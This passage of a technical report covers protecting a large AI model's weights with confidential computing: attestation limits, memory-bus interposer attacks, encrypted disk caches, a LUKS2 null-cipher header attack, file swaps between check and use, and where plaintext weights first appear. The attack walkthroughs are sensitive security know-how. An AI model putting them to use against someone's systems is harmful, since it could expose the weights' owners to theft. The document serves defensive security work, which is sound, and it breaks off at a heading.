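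Updates also take time to reach servers. AMD lists firmware for Mior dated August 12, according to The Hacker News, but planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December, a month after the attack became public. If the owner raised the minimum version on the day the attack became public, servers still waiting for the update couldn't load the model after a restart. If the owner waited for the server makers, the broker would keep accepting machines that could forge their measurements.

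As with disabling a wrapping key, raising the minimum doesn't affect servers that have already loaded the model. The owner has to restart them on the new firmware and make them attest again.

Manufacturers can also revoke a single machine's certificate, but only once they know its key has been stolen. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod, a user on Intel's forum, raised the related problem that an attacker could take the key from a processor months or years before its new owner installs it.

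### The manufacturers' reply to physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attacks that use memory-bus interposers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) puts such attacks out of scope and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. AMD's threat model does cover Mior, because it treats the hypervisor and BIOS as hostile.

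A software update couldn't fix the memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the encryption engine through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. Intel's older TEE for consumer processors varied the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Server processors gave up this variation to protect up to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

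The exclusion is easiest to defend in a large provider's data center, where the provider controls who enters, records their visits and can inspect the servers. Rezabek and colleagues also argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering with customers' machines. This argument is reasonable for the company but weaker for an individual technician, who might accept a bribe larger than several years' salary.

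Besides insiders, De Meulemeester and colleagues list supply-chain tampering and government-compelled access as possible routes. Both are plausible for a model that a state wants badly enough. An owner who uses a guarded data center therefore still depends on the provider's physical security, although confidential computing is often sold as a way to avoid trusting the provider.

The exclusion is much harder to accept on a customer's own premises. A bank that runs a developer's model in its own data center, for example, owns the server, employs the people who maintain it and can open it without anyone outside the bank noticing. The equipment that the bank or one of its engineers would need to take the weights costs less than $1,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model.

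NVIDIA's reference design for customers' premises still protects the weights from a remote intruder or from an administrator who uses ordinary tools, but not from a customer who is prepared to modify the hardware.

For that, the developer needs safeguards besides attestation, such as locked and sealed cabinets, unannounced inspections and a contract with severe penalties. The developer and the bank could also put the bank's dedicated servers in a third company's data center, where neither has unsupervised access. A developer may reasonably refuse to ship the weights of its most valuable models.

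### Restricting which machines may ask

The simplest additional check is whether the processor is on the owner's list of approved processors. Each processor has a unique identity, which the manufacturer's certificate links to its signing key. Someone who extracts the key from a second-hand Xeon can forge the software measurement, but can't pass that Xeon off as a processor on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend this check for machines known to be in secure locations.

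An attacker then has to reach one of the hundred listed machines, or have stolen a key from one before the owner listed its processor. To deal with keys stolen earlier, Sakurai suggests resetting each machine's attestation identity at deployment, where the processor supports it.

An owner who rents servers may not know their identities in advance, but can ask the provider to vouch for them. In Sakurai's system, the organization that manages a machine signs a certificate for the identity of its processor. The broker checks this certificate along with the usual evidence, and this added about 5 milliseconds in tests. The organization can itself revoke the certificate as soon as it sells the machine or suspects an attack.

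Intel has a similar system for its own processors. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel's tool makes these statements valid for five years by default, and there is no built-in way to revoke an individual statement. If a provider sells a server after two years without resetting its identity, the server will still appear to belong to the provider for another three. Bronk and colleagues advise using shorter validity periods and resetting a machine's identity whenever it changes hands.

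Google offers a public registry where anyone can check whether an Intel TDX machine's identity belongs to Google, according to Flashbots, a blockchain infrastructure company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of verified cloud hardware.

These checks establish who claims a machine, and the owner infers from this that it is in a guarded building. Rezabek and colleagues propose stronger evidence that combines the CPU's report with one from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip that the provider has certified. The broker compares the measurements in both reports to check that they come from the same machine. In the version for ordinary rented VMs, the provider runs a software TPM, so the result depends on the provider's honesty. The TPM report takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to Sakurai, but this delay hardly matters for a server that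 loads a terabyte of weights.

Evidence of location may also help against relaying. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie attestation evidence to a network connection. None stopped an attack in which the client verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Encrypting the data key to the public key in the signed report prevents simple forwarding. But if any machine running 7a3f is acceptable, the attacker can redirect the request to one they have already opened.

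None of this helps much when the server is on a customer's premises. An ownership certificate for the bank's server would correctly name the bank as the owner, but the bank is the party the developer is worried about.

### Limits and alerts

Requiring a minimum firmware version excludes machines that still have flaws the manufacturer has fixed in later versions. It doesn't stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, or physical attacks that use interposers, which work on fully updated machines. The owner should still enforce the minimum, because software attacks are easier to repeat across many servers than physical ones.

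The broker can also limit how many keys it releases. This does little for a single model, because one release decrypts all of it, but it is more useful for an owner with several models under separate data keys. Suppose an attacker can forge evidence for one machine that is allowed to run 20 of the owner's models. Without a limit, the attacker could collect all 20 keys in a minute. If the broker releases only one model's key per machine per day, this takes 20 days, and somebody may notice the attack before then.

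The 1 TB model uses all eight GPUs, so its server should need the data key only once each time it starts. If the broker receives a second request while the server is still running, someone may be using a copy of the server's signing key. The broker can withhold the data key after any repeat request until an engineer confirms that the server restarted. A hundred servers that each crash about once every hundred days would cause roughly one false alarm a day.

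The alert works best if the thief requests the data key after the genuine server does. If the thief requests it first, the genuine server's request triggers the alert, but the thief already has the key. A dishonest operator can avoid the alert by leaving the genuine server switched off. Attacks such as Skyfall and DDRop's debug mode don't require a second request, because the host can take the key from the genuine server.

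## Copies on the server's local disks

The 32-byte data key reaches a server almost instantly, but a terabyte of weights takes much longer, so operators often keep a copy of the weights on the server's own disks, where it stays between restarts. The risk depends on whether that copy is encrypted and on what other files the serving software makes from it.

### Why operators cache the weights

At 100 gigabits per second, a 1 TB download takes at least 80 seconds. A server downloads the weights again at every restart, and so must each new replica (an additional server running the same model). According to *InstantInfer* (2026), servers usually start because of a burst of requests, a crash, an update to the weights or settings, or a request for a model that the provider loads only on demand. The paper reports that models already running began to answer within 0.08 to 0.81 seconds, and that when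 a server had to start first, startup accounted for at least 99.6% of the wait.

Local disks help most when many servers load weights at once, because each server has its own. For a single server, they aren't always much faster than a good network. In a prototype from NVIDIA, eight local disks together restored 74 GiB of weights in under five seconds, and at that speed 1 TB would take about a minute. If a hundred servers restarted after a power cut and each needed 1 TB, they could all read it from their own disks in about a minute. Downloading the same 100 TB from a storage service that can send one terabit per second in total would take more than 13 minutes.

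In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a 16 GB model with none of its files already in memory took 201.2 seconds to start from a shared network file system and 138.5 seconds from local storage. The local storage wasn't a disk attached directly to the server, which would probably have been faster still.

For small models, caching may save little. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) found that loading the weights accounted for only 5–11% of startup time. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, found that vLLM took 20.32 seconds to start a 3-billion-parameter model, mostly because of CPU work such as importing software libraries. But they also found that loading time grows in proportion to model size, while much of the other work stays the same. In *Tangram* (2025), loading dominated startup time once the researchers shortened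 the other steps. For a 1 TB model, loading the weights is likely to be the main delay.

### Where common tools put the copy

The simplest cache is a download directory. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the layout that Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp share. By default, the files go into `.cache/huggingface/hub` in the user's home directory. Each large file is named after its SHA-256 hash, and each version of the model has a folder of links to its files, so old and new versions can be kept together.

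In a Kubernetes cluster, the cache usually belongs to the machine rather than to one program. KServe, a tool for serving models on Kubernetes, can store chosen models on the machines' local disks, and several pods on a machine can share one copy. This avoids downloading a large model every time a pod starts, which, according to KServe's *Announcing* (2024), can make start-up times unmanageable.

AWS's *Model weights caching and image caching* describes a similar feature. AWS's software downloads the weights to a directory on the host before the pods start. The pods can read the files but not change them. Each deployment has its own directory, so two deployments of the 1 TB model on one machine take up 2 TB. The software removes the files when the customer deletes the deployment.

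Some operators build the weights into the container image instead. According to the documentation of KubeAI, another serving tool, Kubernetes keeps downloaded images on each machine, so a model server that restarts on the same machine can usually reuse one. With confidential containers, software inside the VM downloads and unpacks the image, as Arm's *Confidential Containers* explains, so the host never has the unpacked files. However, a new VM generally can't use an image cached on the host.

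The fourth method is a shared network volume, which NVIDIA's *Model Caching* recommends for small clusters. One job downloads the model, and every pod then reads the same copy. A separate NVIDIA caching service gives pods read-only access to such a volume, or gives each pod its own copy if the cluster has no shared storage. Anyone who can read a shared volume can get the model files without breaking into a GPU server.

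NVIDIA offers a way for large clusters to avoid most of these downloads by having a new server copy the weights from the GPU memory of one that is already running. But weights in GPU memory are plaintext, so the connection between the servers needs its own encryption.

These caches generally contain the files as the server received them, so they hold ciphertext only if the owner encrypted the weights before uploading them.

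### What each kind of cache reveals

The table compares three kinds of cache. The host administrator is whoever controls the operating system or hypervisor that handles the disk, and the next tenant is the customer who rents the machine afterwards.

| On the disk | Host administrator | Thief of the drive | Next tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's ciphertext, unchanged | Ciphertext | Ciphertext | At most ciphertext |
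| Plaintext files on a disk that encrypts itself | The weights | Ciphertext, if the disk was locked | Nothing, if the operator replaced the disk's key |
| Plaintext files on an ordinary disk | The weights | The weights | The weights, unless the operator erased them |

A cache of the first kind is no more sensitive than the storage bucket. Confidential AI uses this kind for models that run on a customer's machines. The provider sends an encrypted volume, which the customer stores without decrypting. The server still needs the data key each time it starts, so it can't load the model from a cached copy if the key broker is down.

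AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2* describes a hardware module that encrypts everything on a rented machine's local NVMe disks, with a different key for each customer and volume. AWS says its staff can't access the module. When the customer stops or terminates the machine, the module destroys the key, so the next tenant can't read the old data. Customers can't turn this encryption off or supply their own key.

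On a server that a company owns, the operator has to set up the protection. Self-encrypting drives often ship without a password and decrypt their data for any computer they are connected to. If the operator never sets a password, someone who steals the drive can read the weights by plugging it in.

### Why disk encryption doesn't stop a compromised host

A self-encrypting disk decrypts any data the host reads, whichever program requests it. An intruder with administrator rights on the host can therefore copy the weight files with an ordinary copy command and get plaintext. AWS's network-attached disks behave the same way. According to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*, a separate card encrypts every block before it leaves the machine, and the disk appears normal to the operating system.

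Encryption by the host's software has the same weakness and may also expose the key. Longhorn's *Volume Encryption* describes how this Kubernetes storage system keeps the volume key in a Kubernetes Secret, which the cluster passes to the machine that mounts the volume. A cluster administrator who can read Secrets can take the key, and so can someone who controls that machine.

Developers of confidential VMs therefore rejected this approach early. A 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference classed qcow2, a common virtual disk format that supports encryption, as unsuitable for a host that the VM's owner doesn't trust. The program that runs the VM holds the passphrase and decrypts the disk before passing the data to the VM.

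### A volume key that exists only in memory

The confidential VM can itself encrypt the disk. At boot, it generates a random volume key, keeps it only in protected memory, and uses it to format the disk as an encrypted volume. The host can read only ciphertext. Once the VM shuts down, the key is lost and nobody, including the VM's owner, can decrypt the disk.

In the Confidential Containers project, the host supplies an empty disk for temporary data that doesn't fit in memory, and software in the VM encrypts the disk and adds integrity checks, according to a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference. Anjuna's product works similarly. According to the company's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk*, the settings for encryption and integrity stay in the VM's encrypted memory, so the host can tamper only with the encrypted data.

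Apple uses the same idea in the servers that answer AI requests from its devices. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a security processor picks new random keys for the data volume at every reboot, so that users' data can't survive the reboot even if a programming error writes it to disk. The method would work equally well for plaintext weights.

However, the cache also disappears at every reboot. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, from All Systems Go!, proposes preserving the cache by storing the volume key in a key broker, which releases the key to the VM after attestation. Alternatively, an operator of the 1 TB model can keep the owner's ciphertext on an ordinary local disk and use the temporary volume only for files that the server creates after decryption. After a reboot, the server then has to recreate these files but doesn't have to download the model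 again.

A host could still recover a volume key from memory with an attack such as Skyfall.

### How a host can attack an encrypted volume

A volume that outlasts the VM gives the host time to tamper with it. Linux systems usually encrypt disks in a format called LUKS2. Its header contains the volume key, encrypted with a passphrase, and the name of the cipher that protects the data. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reported that eight confidential-computing systems trusted this header although the host could change it. An attack on a weight cache would go as follows:

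1. The host copies the header of a disk that the VM has already encrypted.
2. The host changes the cipher for the data to the "null" cipher, which returns data unchanged, and leaves the encrypted volume key as it was.
3. The VM boots, passes attestation, obtains its passphrase and opens the disk without an error.
4. The VM saves decrypted weights to what it treats as an encrypted disk, and the host reads them.

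Attestation doesn't detect this attack, because the VM is running the approved software. Trail of Bits found no sign that anyone had used it, and seven of the eight projects have fixed the flaw. The eighth, Confidential Containers, wasn't using the code in production. The fix is to copy the header into protected memory, check it there, and then open the disk with that copy. Trail of Bits also advises those who check attestation reports to reject the older software versions.

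Red Hat (2026) describes another attack, in which the host prepares the encrypted volume itself and so knows the volume key. The host locks this key to the VM's virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, using a public key that it can easily obtain. The VM then opens the disk as if it were its own. To prevent this, the VM needs signed evidence of where the volume key was created. A VM that generates a new key and reformats the disk at every boot avoids this attack.

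Even if the key is safe, the host can restore an older version of the encrypted disk's contents. Adding authentication tags to the encryption doesn't prevent this, because the host can restore the old tags too. Red Hat sees no good general defense in Linux today. A signed tree of hashes protects finished weights from this attack, but only because they never change.

### Files made from the weights

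Serving software often creates new files after decryption, and the owner's encryption doesn't cover them. For example, an operator who converts the 8-bit model to 4 bits for a test leaves a 500 GB copy on the disk, and that copy is probably almost as capable as the original.

Compiled models are a less obvious kind of copy, since their engine files often include the weights. NVIDIA's *Caching Models* describes cached profiles of a model for particular inference engines and types of GPU, and one model can have several. vLLM also saves compiled code on the local disk so that later starts can skip compilation. This code mostly reveals the model's architecture, but someone who can change it may be able to run their own code on the server. NVIDIA suggests storing these files on a second shared volume, where one altered copy could affect many servers.

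The most complete copy comes from snapshots made for fast restarts. NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot starts a model once, saves its state, and lets later servers resume from that state. NVIDIA's driver copies the GPU's memory into host memory, then the program CRIU writes the whole process to a folder on shared storage. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the snapshot was 129 GiB. An improved version of CRIU restored the process in 15 seconds, compared with 119 seconds for the standard version.

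None of the steps NVIDIA describes encrypts the snapshot, which contains the weights in plaintext and any keys still in the program's memory. Someone who copies it may not need the data key, because the restored program continues from a point after the model has loaded. A key broker therefore can't control where the model starts next.

NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers* calls the feature experimental. It works best with a single GPU, so it isn't yet a normal option for the eight-GPU server. By default, automatic snapshots are deleted with their deployment, but the "Retain" setting keeps them. The snapshot program runs with full privileges on each host and reads the inference server's memory from outside. It couldn't read a confidential VM's memory this way, so an operator would have to take the snapshot inside the VM and encrypt it before it left.

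Backups copy whatever is on a disk, including files nobody meant to keep. Longhorn keeps backups of an encrypted volume encrypted, and AWS's disk encryption also covers disk snapshots. But anyone with permission to restore a backup can read it, and deleting cached weights from the server doesn't delete them from earlier backups. Crash dumps can also write weights to disk, as can swapping, which moves data from memory to disk when memory runs short. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, disabled both in their confidential VM.

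### Files swapped between check and use

An attacker who can write to the cache may change what the server runs, for example by replacing the model with an older version. Some older file formats also allow code to run during loading, which an attacker could use to steal the weights from inside the approved VM.

Checking the file's hash prevents this only if the server then uses the bytes it checked. Many programs check a file and then give its path to the inference library, which opens the file again. The attacker can replace the file between the two reads. A hash in the file's name doesn't help either. Hugging Face's lookup procedure checks that the file exists, but doesn't recompute the hash.

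Li and colleagues tested two loaders on a real Intel TDX machine with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. One loader checked the files and then opened them by path. The other kept the checked bytes in memory and built the model from them. When they replaced the weight file after the check, all 180 outputs from the first loader changed, while all 180 from the second stayed the same. When they replaced the file before the check, neither loader would start.

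The second loader took a median of 6.17 seconds to start, compared with 5.62 seconds for the first. Across 12 boots, the average ratio was 1.08, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.30, so the test doesn't show whether the safer method is slower. The files were small and the machine had already read them during boot, so the difference in loading time could be different for a terabyte.

A server can use this method without holding the whole 1 TB model in memory. It can copy one 16 MiB chunk of ciphertext at a time into protected memory, check its tag, decrypt the chunk, and pass the result directly to the next stage. It should copy the chunk before checking it, because the host could otherwise change the chunk between the check and the decryption. The loader loses this protection if it writes the decrypted chunks to a file on an unprotected disk and opens that file later.

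The alternative is to make the files impossible to change. Li and colleagues also put the model in a read-only image that was part of the VM's measurement, and both loaders then gave identical results. For larger models, a FOSDEM talk recommends dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a read-only disk against a tree of hashes as the software reads it. This makes it safe to open a file a second time.

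AWS gives its pods read-only access to the cached weights, which is weaker protection. A pod cannot alter the files, but a host administrator can still replace them because they are in a directory on the host.

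## Where plaintext first appears on the server

After a server passes attestation, it has the 32-byte data key in memory and the 1 TB model as ciphertext, either on its disks or arriving over the network. The first readable copy of the weights usually appears when a program called the loader decrypts them with the key and passes them to the GPUs. It can appear earlier if the storage company decrypts the files, or later if only the accelerator has the key.

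### The loader step by step

Suppose the model contains a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. At one byte per weight it takes up 64 MiB, or four 16 MiB chunks, and each of the eight GPUs needs an eighth of it. The loader, which is often part of the inference server, handles the matrix roughly like this:

1. Find the matrix. The file's header shows that it occupies, for example, chunks 40 to 43.
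2. Read a chunk. The loader copies the ciphertext of chunk 40 into its own memory.
3. Decrypt the chunk and check its tag. AES-GCM takes the data key, the nonce and the ciphertext, and writes 16 MiB of plaintext into an output buffer. If the tag doesn't match, the loader erases the output and stops.
4. Assemble the matrix. The loader copies the plaintext into a 64 MiB buffer and repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other three chunks.
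5. Divide it. The loader cuts the matrix into eight pieces of 8 MiB and converts them if the inference software needs a different layout.
6. Hand it over. The loader gives the GPU driver the address of each piece, and the driver arranges the copy into GPU memory.

Plaintext first appears in step 3. Many cipher libraries decrypt the data and compute the tag in one pass, so the output buffer briefly holds decrypted weights before the library verifies the tag.

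Step 6 can create another copy of the weights. A GPU normally fetches data from host memory itself, so the data must stay in place during the transfer. The driver therefore uses pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, and first copies the weights there if they are somewhere else. In confidential-computing mode, the driver also encrypts the weights for the transfer, but the loader still passes them to the driver as plaintext. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), AI applications need no changes for this mode because NVIDIA changed its runtime library and drivers instead.

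### Where host memory can hold the weights

| Place | How plaintext gets there |
|---|---|
| Decryption buffer | The cipher writes its output there |
| Matrix buffers | The loader assembles, divides and converts the weights |
| File cache | The operating system keeps recently used files in spare memory |
| Pinned transfer buffer | The GPU driver prepares the weights for transfer |
| Worker processes | Each GPU's process decrypts its own copy |
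| Swap space | The operating system moves data to disk when memory runs short |
| Crash dump | The operating system saves a failed program's memory to a file |

Whether the file cache holds plaintext depends on which software decrypts the files. If the loader decrypts them, the cache holds the same ciphertext as the disk. If the operating system decrypts an encrypted volume, the cache holds plaintext. The example server has 2 TB of main memory, enough to cache the entire model, so the operating system may keep the cached copy while the model runs.

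Worker processes can create more copies of the plaintext. Inference software commonly starts one process for each GPU, and each process needs only an eighth of the weights. But each GCM tag covers a whole chunk, so a process has to decrypt the full chunk to check any part of it. If the software divides the example matrix by rows, each process needs half a chunk and decrypts a whole one. If it divides the matrix by columns, each process needs part of all four chunks and has to decrypt all 64 MiB.

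If this happened with every matrix, the eight processes would decrypt a total of 8 TB to load 1 TB, and each would briefly hold weights meant for the others. The owner can avoid this by dividing the matrices before encrypting them, so that each GPU's share has its own chunks. The package is then awkward to use on servers that don't have eight GPUs.

### Decryption by the storage service or an ordinary host

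If a storage service decrypts the files, the first plaintext appears on the storage company's machines, where the company and any account with the necessary permissions can read it. Running the inference server in a confidential VM would protect the copies made after the download, but a thief with the right credentials could still download the same files directly from the storage service.

If an ordinary server decrypts the files instead, the plaintext first appears in the loader's memory. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, notes that the host operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read data there. On a rented virtual machine, the operator of the hypervisor can take a snapshot of the whole memory without logging in.

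This arrangement is cheap, but it offers little protection against an intruder on the server or a dishonest operator.

### Decryption in a confidential VM

In a confidential VM the loader does the same work, but its buffers are in private memory that the host can't read. The loader, the inference server and the VM's own operating system can still read the weights.

Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service uses such a VM with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential-computing mode. In NVIDIA's design for customers' premises, the GPU driver runs inside the VM and the host has none. The VM's image also disables remote login and has no administrator shell, so the customer's staff have no ordinary way to access it.

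Some of a confidential VM's memory has to stay readable from outside, because the VM exchanges data with network cards, disks and GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the processor lets a VM mark pages as shared, which allows anyone on the system to access them. The GPU can reach only these shared pages, so NVIDIA's driver encrypts data before putting it there.

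The protection therefore depends on software placing each piece of data on the right kind of page. If a faulty library copies the 64 MiB matrix to a shared page before the driver encrypts the matrix, the host can read it, even though the VM is running the approved image and its attestation evidence is still valid.

### How AWS Nitro shuts out the operator

Amazon takes a different approach with the Nitro System, which underlies its rented machines. It tries to ensure that its own staff have no way to reach a customer's memory, whether or not the processor encrypts it. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, divides it into three parts:

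- Nitro Cards handle storage and networking on custom hardware, physically separate from the server's processor.
- The Nitro Hypervisor divides the machine among customers. It has no shell and no remote login.
- The Nitro Security Chip guards against unauthorized changes to the firmware.

The hypervisor also has no networking software, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. It waits for instructions and never initiates communication with other parts of the system. If it did, AWS would treat this as a sign of a firmware flaw or a break-in and alert its operators.

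AWS says nobody, including operators with the highest privileges, can log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory. Operators maintain the hosts with a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The drawback is that AWS's engineers can't debug a rare fault on the machine where it happens and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

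When a loader decrypts the 1 TB model on such a machine, the plaintext first appears in the memory of the owner's VM. AWS's operators can't read it if the controls work as described, but the owner's engineers can if they have login access. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to shut out their own staff too. The owner can build an attestable machine image without interactive access, include only trusted software, make all storage read-only and block access with a firewall inside the machine.

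The main objection to Nitro is that AWS designed the system that is supposed to keep AWS out. With a confidential VM, the owner relies on AMD or Intel to keep out a separate company that runs the servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders may find restrictions like Nitro's hard to verify, although they note that a third party has checked AWS's.

That third party was NCC Group, whose 2023 review of the architecture supported AWS's claims, according to Wilson. AWS also writes the restrictions into its service terms. In 2026 it launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which separates virtual machines, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof. The proof covers memory safety, the correctness of the isolation logic and the absence of unauthorized information flow between virtual machines.

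This is stronger evidence than most cloud companies offer. But the proof only covers isolation between VMs, so the owner's inference server could still have a flaw, and the 2023 review doesn't cover components added later. A government could also order AWS to change the system.

Nitro and confidential VMs can complement each other. Mior and Skyfall, the software attacks on AMD processors described earlier, require control of the hypervisor, which by design AWS's operators don't have. On AWS machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, an intruder who gained control of the hypervisor would still have to defeat the processor's protection.

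AWS's GPU machines seem to fit a design, described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, that treats the accelerator as an extension of a protected VM. The hardware or hypervisor lets only that VM use the accelerator. The weights travel from the VM to the accelerator unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't consider the design fully secure and warn of possible side-channel attacks. The accelerator also needs its own isolation and memory encryption, and its debugging features must be disabled.

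### Confidential Bare Metal

On a bare-metal server, one customer rents the whole machine and installs its own operating system. The provider has no hypervisor there through which to reach the weights, but it usually keeps another route through the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the motherboard that works even when the main processor is off. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that technicians can use this controller to view the screen, update firmware and control the power.

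Lambda, a cloud company, operates this controller on the bare-metal machines it rents out to monitor the hardware and control how the machines start. Customers can use a security chip on each machine to attest what the machine is running. AWS also uses Nitro hardware to keep control of the main boards in its bare-metal servers.

On October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal for model developers that use other companies' servers. The developer manages the software on a dedicated server, while hardware isolation, attestation and access controls protect the model, according to Sina News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA says developers verify the environment themselves and don't have to trust the infrastructure provider.

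The plaintext would again first appear in the server's main memory, where the developer's software and any of its administrators with sufficient access can read it. NVIDIA's confidential VM design instead uses a locked image that nobody is supposed to log in to. A developer worried about its own staff would have to add similar restrictions.

NVIDIA doesn't explain on its product page how Confidential Bare Metal protects main memory or limits the provider's management controller, so a developer can't easily compare it with a confidential VM. Attacks with memory interposers may also remain possible, because the provider still has physical access to the machine.

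At the launch, NVIDIA extended its confidential computing to several larger or newer systems, including the Grace Blackwell NVL72 and the eight-GPU DGX Rubin NVL8. Sina News reports that Cohere plans to add the bare-metal option to its Model Vault service and that Google Cloud is extending support to machines with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72.

### One protected environment or two

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deliver weights to an accelerator that has its own TEE. In one, only the accelerator has the key. In the other, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

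With two TEEs, a weight of 0.5 changes form several times:

| Location | Form of the weight |
|---|---|
| Disk or storage bucket | Ciphertext under the owner's data key |
| Private memory of the confidential VM | 0.5 |
| Shared buffer in host memory | Ciphertext under a key shared by the driver and the GPU |
| GPU memory | 0.5 |

The CPU needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) in this arrangement because it handles the weights as plaintext after removing one kind of encryption and before applying the other. An attacker can therefore target either the CPU or the GPU.

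With a single TEE, the weights stay encrypted under the data key until they reach the accelerator. The accelerator either generates the key itself or obtains it from a key service after proving its identity and state. The software on the CPU passes along data it can't read, so the host doesn't need a TEE.

This would protect the weights from attacks on the CPU. A forged CPU report wouldn't release the key if the key service accepted only evidence from the accelerator, and an attacker exploiting a flaw like Skyfall would find no weights or data key in the processor's cache. The weights' security would then depend on the accelerator's own firmware and signing keys.

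It would also make loading less flexible. The CPU couldn't divide or convert encrypted matrices, so the owner would have to prepare them in the exact form each GPU needs, or the GPUs would have to do this after decrypting them. Each of the eight GPUs in the example would have to obtain a key, or one would have to pass its key securely to the others.

### Whether any product decrypts only on the accelerator

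NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200s in the example, use two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that confidential computing on these GPUs relies on a CPU with AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. When the VM starts, the driver on the CPU and the firmware on the GPU agree on a session key. This key protects data sent between them, and the driver needs the plaintext of any data it encrypts for the GPU.

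Blackwell GPUs can also use encryption built into the connection, if the CPU supports it. This removes the shared buffer, but the GPU then fetches the weights from the VM's memory, where they are still plaintext. The session key and the built-in encryption both protect the weights during transfer to the GPU, but the CPU can still access them in plaintext.

The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 doesn't appear to change this. NVIDIA describes it as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, which puts the CPUs inside the protected area.

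Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite NVIDIA's H100 as an example of an accelerator with native confidential computing, but they name no product that receives weights encrypted under a key the CPU never has. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs therefore don't receive weights this way, though another manufacturer's accelerator might. The secure component that Thiergart and colleagues want inside accelerators, described earlier, would make it possible to keep the key from the CPU.

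| Who decrypts | First plaintext | Who can read it there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storage service | The storage company's machines | The company and any account with the right permissions | Ordinary encrypted cloud storage |
| An ordinary host | The loader's memory | Host administrators, the hypervisor's operator and intruders with similar access | A standard GPU server |
| A confidential VM | The VM's private memory | Software inside the VM | Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted |
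| A VM on AWS Nitro | The VM's memory | Software in the VM and anyone the owner lets log in | Amazon's GPU machines |
| A Confidential Bare Metal server | The server's main memory | The model owner's software and administrators | Launched in October 2026 |
| The accelerator alone | Accelerator memory | Software running on the accelerator | None of NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell GPUs |

The "who can read" column assumes that the protections work. An attack on the processor, the hypervisor or the accelerator could let the host's operator read the plaintext in any of the last four rows.

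### What encrypted memory means to the software inside

Memory encryption doesn't change the data a program inside a TEE reads. The processor encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and decrypts it when the program reads it back. If the loader stores a weight of 0.5 and the inference server later reads that address, the server gets 0.5. Cohere notes that code runs normally from the application's point of view.

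"Encrypted memory" can also mean a much weaker protection. AWS says that machines with recent processors, starting with AMD's Milan and Intel's Ice Lake generations, always encrypt their memory, but that those with SEV-SNP enabled use a separate key for each customer's VM. When the whole server shares one key, the processor decrypts memory for the hypervisor as well as for the customer's VM. A compromised hypervisor can therefore read plaintext, although someone who removes a memory module gets only ciphertext. AWS describes memory encryption as an extra defense against physical attacks and relies on hardware isolation to keep its system software out.

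Even a separate key doesn't protect against a bug in the approved software. Suppose a user sends an inference server a 40-byte request with a stated length of 4,000 bytes. A server that doesn't check the length might copy 4,000 bytes into its reply, including 3,960 bytes of whatever was next to the request in memory. The processor decrypts those bytes because an approved program is reading them, and the server sends them to the user over a properly encrypted connection.

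At 3,960 bytes per reply, an attacker would need at least 250 million requests to collect a terabyte of weights, and someone would probably notice that much traffic. But a single reply could happen to contain the data key, which would let an attacker who already has the ciphertext decrypt the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several other ways to attack the TEE. An error in the code that reads model files or user data could let an attacker run programs inside it. The host carries the TEE's network traffic, so it could impersonate a key service or a name server and send malformed replies to the software that contacts them. Flaws in the Linux kernel or in machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch would also put the weights at risk.

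They therefore recommend leaving out everything the loader doesn't need. The image can start from an empty container, with only the required libraries added, and the TEE should be able to contact only a short list of services. They also suggest writing the loader to work with many models and contain no secrets. The owner can then let others inspect the code, and may not have to approve a new image each time the model changes.

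### Shortening the exposure

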